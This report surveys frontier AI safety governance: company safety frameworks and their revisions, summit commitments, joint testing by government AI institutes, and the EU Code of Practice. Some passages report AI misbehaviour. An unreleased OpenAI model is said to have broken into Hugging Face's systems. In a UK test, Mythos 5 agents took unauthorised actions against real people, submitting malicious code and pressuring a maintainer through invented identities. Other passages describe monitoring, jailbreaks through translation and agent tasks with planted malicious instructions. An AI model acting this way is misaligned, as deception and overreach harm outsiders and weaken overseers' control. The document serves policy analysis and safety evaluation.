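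The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and described stronger safeguards for release. A version of Astra is now on the market.

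This is good evidence that a framework can make a company spend money and accept delays. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, as a cautious company should. It also paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

The threshold was not the only reason OpenAI slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited both events as reasons for slowing down. Since Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the model that broke into Hugging Face had not received that rating. Its escape was as much a failure of containment as a sign of great ability, and thresholds based on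 ability can miss such failures. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself.

OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to argue for safety even when no test has shown that a model crossed a threshold.

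### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025, more than half of them around the time of the Paris summit.

| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Around February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, and xAI with a draft |

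The cluster of frameworks published around February 2025 suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish, although it carried no penalty. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had counted only four published frameworks that met its definition. However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The Seoul text did not appoint anyone to keep such a list, so the public relies on METR, a non-profit, for it.

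A company can also publish a framework that leaves out much of what it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements, seven of which correspond closely to the four steps in the Seoul text.

| Seoul step | Element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
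| | Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Set thresholds | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Keep risks below them | Security for model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Stop if necessary | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Every framework has safeguards, but fewer say when the company would stop deployment or development, which would cost it far more than filtering dangerous requests. Only six of the 20 companies that signed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. Cohere had none of these three elements. Its framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are serious but not what most frontier developers mean by catastrophic risk.

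Even companies that set thresholds for the same danger use different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Meta asks what frontier AI would "uniquely enable". A fixed baseline has the advantage that the threshold doesn't move as the rest of the industry improves. If Meta's baseline includes rivals' models, a model could exceed the threshold when it is the first of its kind but fall below it once competitors catch up. The shared thresholds that governments promised in Seoul would have settled such questions.

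METR's count shows whether an element is present but shows little about how good it is. Stelling and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

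The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Few companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified which capability would make them pause development. This is consistent with METR's finding that eight frameworks include conditions for halting development, because a company can promise to stop under certain conditions without defining them precisely enough for anyone to tell when they have been met.

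These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which are much less strict than a nuclear regulator's requirements would be. They also measure documents rather than conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

There is much less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to report them. Its current policy calls for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed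 its main procedures but does not judge whether its models are safe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The Seoul commitments made no exception for cases where a competitor is careless, but some of the companies that signed them have since added one to their own frameworks. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said until April 2025 that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Its updated framework allowed riskier models with sufficient safeguards and added an exception for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Fortune reported that the changes divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework voluntarily.

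Anthropic had a similar exception for longer than many people realised. GovAI found that the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul commitments, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover a competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

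The February 2026 revision went further, removing the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to take rivals into account in three situations. The first two involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

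| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
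| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

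GovAI points out that the new policy also reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic previously planned for strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches can lead to different results when companies know little about each other, although they sound like the same bargain.

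Suppose two companies are both willing to cooperate but cannot see each other's safeguards. If each starts out strict and relaxes only on evidence that the other is careless, both stay strict and get 3 points each in the two-company game from the first section. If each starts out lax and tightens only on strong evidence that the other is strict, both stay lax and get 2 points each. The difference comes entirely from what each company does without evidence. Companies will often be in this situation because they keep many of their safeguards secret. Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could supply some of the missing evidence, which would make Anthropic's conditions easier to trigger.

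### The case for the revision and the case against it

Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly by describing how hard it had been to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question either. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It could do this alone, but it doubted that it could persuade competitors or governments to act on such ambiguous evidence.

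The next set of safeguards would have been far more demanding. Karnofsky, who led the revision, saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against government-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Staff have a strong incentive to find that a model is just below a threshold if admitting that it has crossed would force their company to stop.

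That argument is serious because it applies to any promise in which the company does its own measuring. The stricter the consequence, the more the company gains from a lenient test. But having an independent evaluator do the measuring would deal with the same problem. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed for comprehensive outside review of its risk assessments. That was a fair point in February 2026, but it is weaker now that METR works inside the company.

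Karnofsky and Anthropic gave slightly different reasons for the change. In the policy, Anthropic attributes it to a collective action problem. Karnofsky's main reason was that the old design had flaws, and he wrote that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He might support slower development if the rest of the industry could guarantee the same, but he considers such a guarantee implausible. Someone who shares his view will regard Anthropic's conditional promises as less important than the safeguards it can build by itself. For example, he credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks, because it gave many teams a common goal.

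Researchers at GovAI initially disliked the revision. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because openly breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that defends a risky release. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, but it chooses the goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

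They became more positive, mainly because they thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not honour. That is a good reason for Anthropic to stop implying that it would pause alone, but a weaker reason for it to promise so little in a close race. It could, for instance, have kept the stricter safeguards as its default and required its board to explain publicly each decision to fall below them. Its current policy takes a step in this direction by requiring the board's approval when comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed.

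The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so on a generous reading it kept its word. But if a company can drop the promise to stop by publishing its reasons, the promise was weaker than it appeared.

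### New Delhi changes the subject

The summits did not return to this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how their focus broadened from the existential risks of frontier AI at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, to AI's real-world effects at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In New Delhi, the Indian government announced another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, with leading frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam.

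Under these commitments, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, combined results, according to Fortune (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reported that the Indian government hopes the results will inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies will also improve how they evaluate AI in different languages and settings, according to IAPP.

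The New Delhi commitments do not replace the Seoul ones, because neither promise sets a limit on risk or a duty to stop. They also demand much less of the companies, since publishing usage statistics is unlikely to delay a release. The work on languages might still help with safety. OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test used translation to disguise forbidden questions, and a company that tests its safeguards only in English could easily miss such weaknesses. However, the language promise is mostly about making AI work well for more people, and a company could keep it without testing for dangerous abilities.

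### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed parallel AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, test and red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety.

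Much of this resembles the White House pledges. The main difference from Seoul is that the companies did not promise to publish thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they could not keep risks below them. Chinese law already requires security assessments for many public generative AI services, but those rules mostly cover content and data. Chinese developers are familiar with the idea of thresholds, though. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the safety consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

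Zhipu is the only company to have signed both the original Seoul text and the Chinese commitments, and it had no published framework in METR's list. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, are not among the 20 Seoul signatories. Anthropic's second condition requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. It would fail if a Chinese company built such a model and disclosed little about its safeguards, even if there were strong evidence about every American developer.

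## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Competing developers let the same government institute examine their models before release, so government testers could supply some of the evidence that rival companies lack about each other. The two main testers are CAISI in the United States and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They get access through voluntary agreements, and neither appears to have the power to stop a release. Both belong to a network of ten institutes, which has found it surprisingly hard to get the same test score in two countries.

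### Access before release

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic that began in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, because when a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

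NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the agreements support voluntary improvements to products. It did not announce any power to delay a release, and it did not say what CAISI may publish. When the US government wanted to hold back Anthropic's models in June, it used an export-control order instead.

The American and British institutes were fairly open about their first joint tests, in late 2024. Before the release of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, they tested what both models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They published detailed results, but only about four weeks after Anthropic's release and two weeks after OpenAI's. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

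CAISI has since become more secretive. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Unpublished results can still help a developer fix a problem, but they can't reassure a rival or another country.

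UK AISI has a different weakness. Its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it cannot compel a company to share a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it, CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security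 Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The dispute ended quickly. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Britain's AI minister then said that UK AISI would keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But the episode showed that British access depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company defy the US government.

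### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint testing exercises, mostly on models that anyone can download, because the aim was to compare testing methods.

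| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Tests | School maths, reading comprehension, and a benchmark in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking tasks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and hacking tasks |
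| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Other members' work | General input | Translation and human grading; Australia repeated the Mandarin tests | France and Kenya wrote tasks; Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran tests; most translated and graded |

The first exercise produced few findings about safety, but Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second tested whether safeguards also work less well in languages other than English. The institutes took 699 English prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, and translated them into nine other languages, though not always completely. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests, a third model graded the answers, and people checked the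 grades.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, without revealing which was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safety training can weaken outside English.

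The UK-led part of that exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking. It used 40 public challenges in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports lessons about testing methods from this work instead of scores.

In the third exercise, the institutes gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking, and 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, or left out a detail needed to act safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent passed about 46% of the time on average across languages and the smaller one about 23%. These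 rates are far below those for conversations in the second exercise, which may mean that models are less safe as agents. But the rates also reflect competence, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. In English, execution failed on roughly 30% of harmless tasks.

The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, alongside the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In Seah and colleagues' results with the standard prompt, scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models. Model E solved 67.5% of tasks on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 10.5% on the harder one, Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

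Members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded each institute's role and found that the leaders always ran the models. Canada and Kenya had no documented role in running any. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the grading followed Singapore's framework. The published records don't show whether Kenya chose this arrangement. If it did not, it had little control over how the network measured the risks Kenya had raised. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise, so the network's published scores are of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

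### Why agreement on method comes first

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems and got scores from 89.9% to 96.4%. They shared their code and logs, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the differences came from how the code extracted the final answer and how much the model could write before being cut off. Singapore's test had marked some correct answers as wrong, and after corrections its score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American result.

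The reading-comprehension scores were harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake. Llama scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a law had required extra safeguards for models scoring above 80, Llama would have needed them under the American test but not under the other two. Developers would also have had a reason to prefer testing by the institute that put the least effort into its prompts.

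Translation can change what a question tests. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping the user was no longer an infringement. In tests of agents, translators also had to change code. If they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, lowering the agent's score for reasons unrelated to safety.

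The automated grader is another source of error. In the second exercise it disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, often because it accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, it approved advice on testing the DNA in a named person's hair, which the human grader considered unacceptable. Agents were harder to grade. According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the two automated graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and for most languages they were too lenient. In the worst case, if all the first grader's disagreements were failures marked as passes, an agent with a true pass rate of 46% would appear to pass 69% of the time. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to check the first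 two.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affects some models' scores but not others'. As testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed, perhaps because other settings limited its randomness. South Korea repeated the fraud and leak tests at temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant effect. No single correction would therefore make scores at different temperatures comparable. Doubling the amount of text a model could use on a hacking task, from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) to 5 million, mattered less than expected. It produced almost no extra successes, though a stronger model might make better use of the extra text.

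How testers count repeated attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. Its expected average score is 20%. If testers count the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model has about an 89% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance, and the higher one to an attacker who can keep trying. The counting method affects real results, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

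Tests sometimes contain faults that cause models to fail. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. More broadly, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A government could mistake a low score caused by such faults for evidence that a model is harmless.

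A common threshold therefore has to specify, along with a number, the tasks, the languages, how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance, how many attempts to allow and how to check the grader. Otherwise governments may think they have agreed on a limit when each is measuring something different. The countries that promised in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds would have had to agree on these details for the thresholds to mean the same thing everywhere.

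### What the network has agreed

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the group's mandate changed too. The UK became its coordinator for 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that testers should decide what they are measuring before they begin, document their methods so that others can repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. These principles are sensible but too general to settle most of the disagreements in the exercises.

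More detailed guidance followed in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results only on another, usually 20% to 30% of the total. This prevents them from tuning prompts to the questions used for the reported results. It also recommends checking automated graders against human ones and keeping full logs. Testers comparing models should always grade answers the same way, but may use different prompts when measuring the most each model can do.

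The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, experiments on how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and how to interpret results. A threshold for catastrophic risk would depend most on these areas. Members also had not settled how much sensitive information to share, whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it. Institutes in Canada, France and Singapore have since published their own proposals on some of these questions. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus on agents next.

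China is not a member of the network. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The network can still test models in Chinese, as Australia and Canada did in the second exercise, and its members can test any Chinese model available to download. The AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But such tests can start only after a model is public.

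### When a test reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

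In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. They contained it within about an hour.

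The agents already had permission to use the internet, so they did not break out of the test environment. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Those instructions make the incident weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, but they don't fully explain it, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. UK AISI concluded in its report that good containment should not rely on a model to stay within its limits. In October, it published a further examination of why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

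UK AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task as intended. The same rules would be useful at other institutes, which test similar models and could also put people at risk who have not agreed to take part. The network's July guidance advised testers to disable internet access where it was not essential, but mainly to prevent cheating. It left the design of secure environments for agents to other documents.

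Stricter containment would also change scores. In the third joint exercise, an automated scan found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks. An institute that blocks internet access may therefore score a model lower than an institute that allows it, even if both use the same questions and grader. Institutes could put copies of the websites and software that agents need inside a closed network. They would have to use the same copies, or at least publish what their agents could reach, for the results to be comparable.

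## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a model, order changes and fine the developer. But the Act contains only a few lines on how to make a frontier model safe. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

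### The duties behind the Code

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models.

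Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

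Training computation is a practical basis for the threshold because it is easy to count before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk after an alert from its scientific panel.

### How the text was written

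The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, led the work on the Safety and Security chapter. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, while Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* reports more than 1,400 stakeholders.

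The chairs collected comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* until 28 November 2024 and on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* until 15 January 2025. A third draft followed in March, and the final text came out on 10 July, two months late. Deloitte attributes the delay to substantive disagreements.

Companies wanted less demanding rules and more time. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. A week before the Code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, which the Commission refused. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that model developers had had privileged access to the drafters.

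Some changes between drafts did favor the companies. The Act calls, "as appropriate", for key performance indicators, which are numbers that show how well a company is keeping its commitments. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs left these out and warned participants not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead.

The number of commitments for models with systemic risk also fell from 16 to ten, but the drafters merged several of them, so the drop is a poor measure of how much the code was weakened. Outside evaluation, for example, moved from a separate commitment to an appendix that signatories must still follow. Protection for staff who report dangers was weakened more, going from a separate commitment to one of several examples of a healthy risk culture in the final text. The drafters also removed large-scale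 discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory has to do if it is training a model that may turn out to be unusually good at hacking.

The company must write a safety framework, adopt it at least two weeks before release, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

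To identify risks, every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. Companies that report to the OECD, by contrast, can leave out even the most important risk.

To analyse the hacking risk, the company's testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The company then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, for which a word such as "moderate" is enough. Testers need adequate time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. METR had 10 to test Claude Opus 5.5, though Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators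 to meet the Code.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable levels of hacking ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why its use of these levels keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. That can mean withdrawing a model already on the market.

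The company must add safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks. It must also protect the model's weights from insiders and from outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This standard is far more precise than the "appropriately secure environment" in the White House pledges, but a well-funded government could do much more than such a team. The security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

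Signatories must bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. A company can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which addresses one problem with testing through a company's own API. They must also give independent evaluators free access after release, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

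By the release date, the company must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release the model, gives its test results, and includes at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The report must also state what would invalidate that justification. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model.

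The company has 2 days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of the company's systems counts as a cybersecurity breach.

Much of this sequence comes from company frameworks and the Seoul commitments. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks shows which parts were already common.

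| Part of the chapter | In earlier company frameworks | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of dangerous ability | 9 of 12 had capability thresholds | Measurable levels for all four named risks |
| Halting development | 8 of 12 had conditions for it | A duty to halt whenever the risk is unacceptable |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 covered it | A minimum attacker and a list of protective measures |
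| Outside evaluation | The Seoul text left it optional | Expected by default, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | Not among METR's common elements | Deadlines of two to 15 days |

The chapter still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the weakest part of those frameworks. It contains no exception for competing with a careless rival. A company could try to write one into its own criteria, but it would have to justify the exception to a regulator. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to do that when they added such clauses to their voluntary policies.

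### What a signature is worth

A signatory can demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act by showing that it follows the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this gives signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code consistently. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

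A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had signed none of it, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that this was because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

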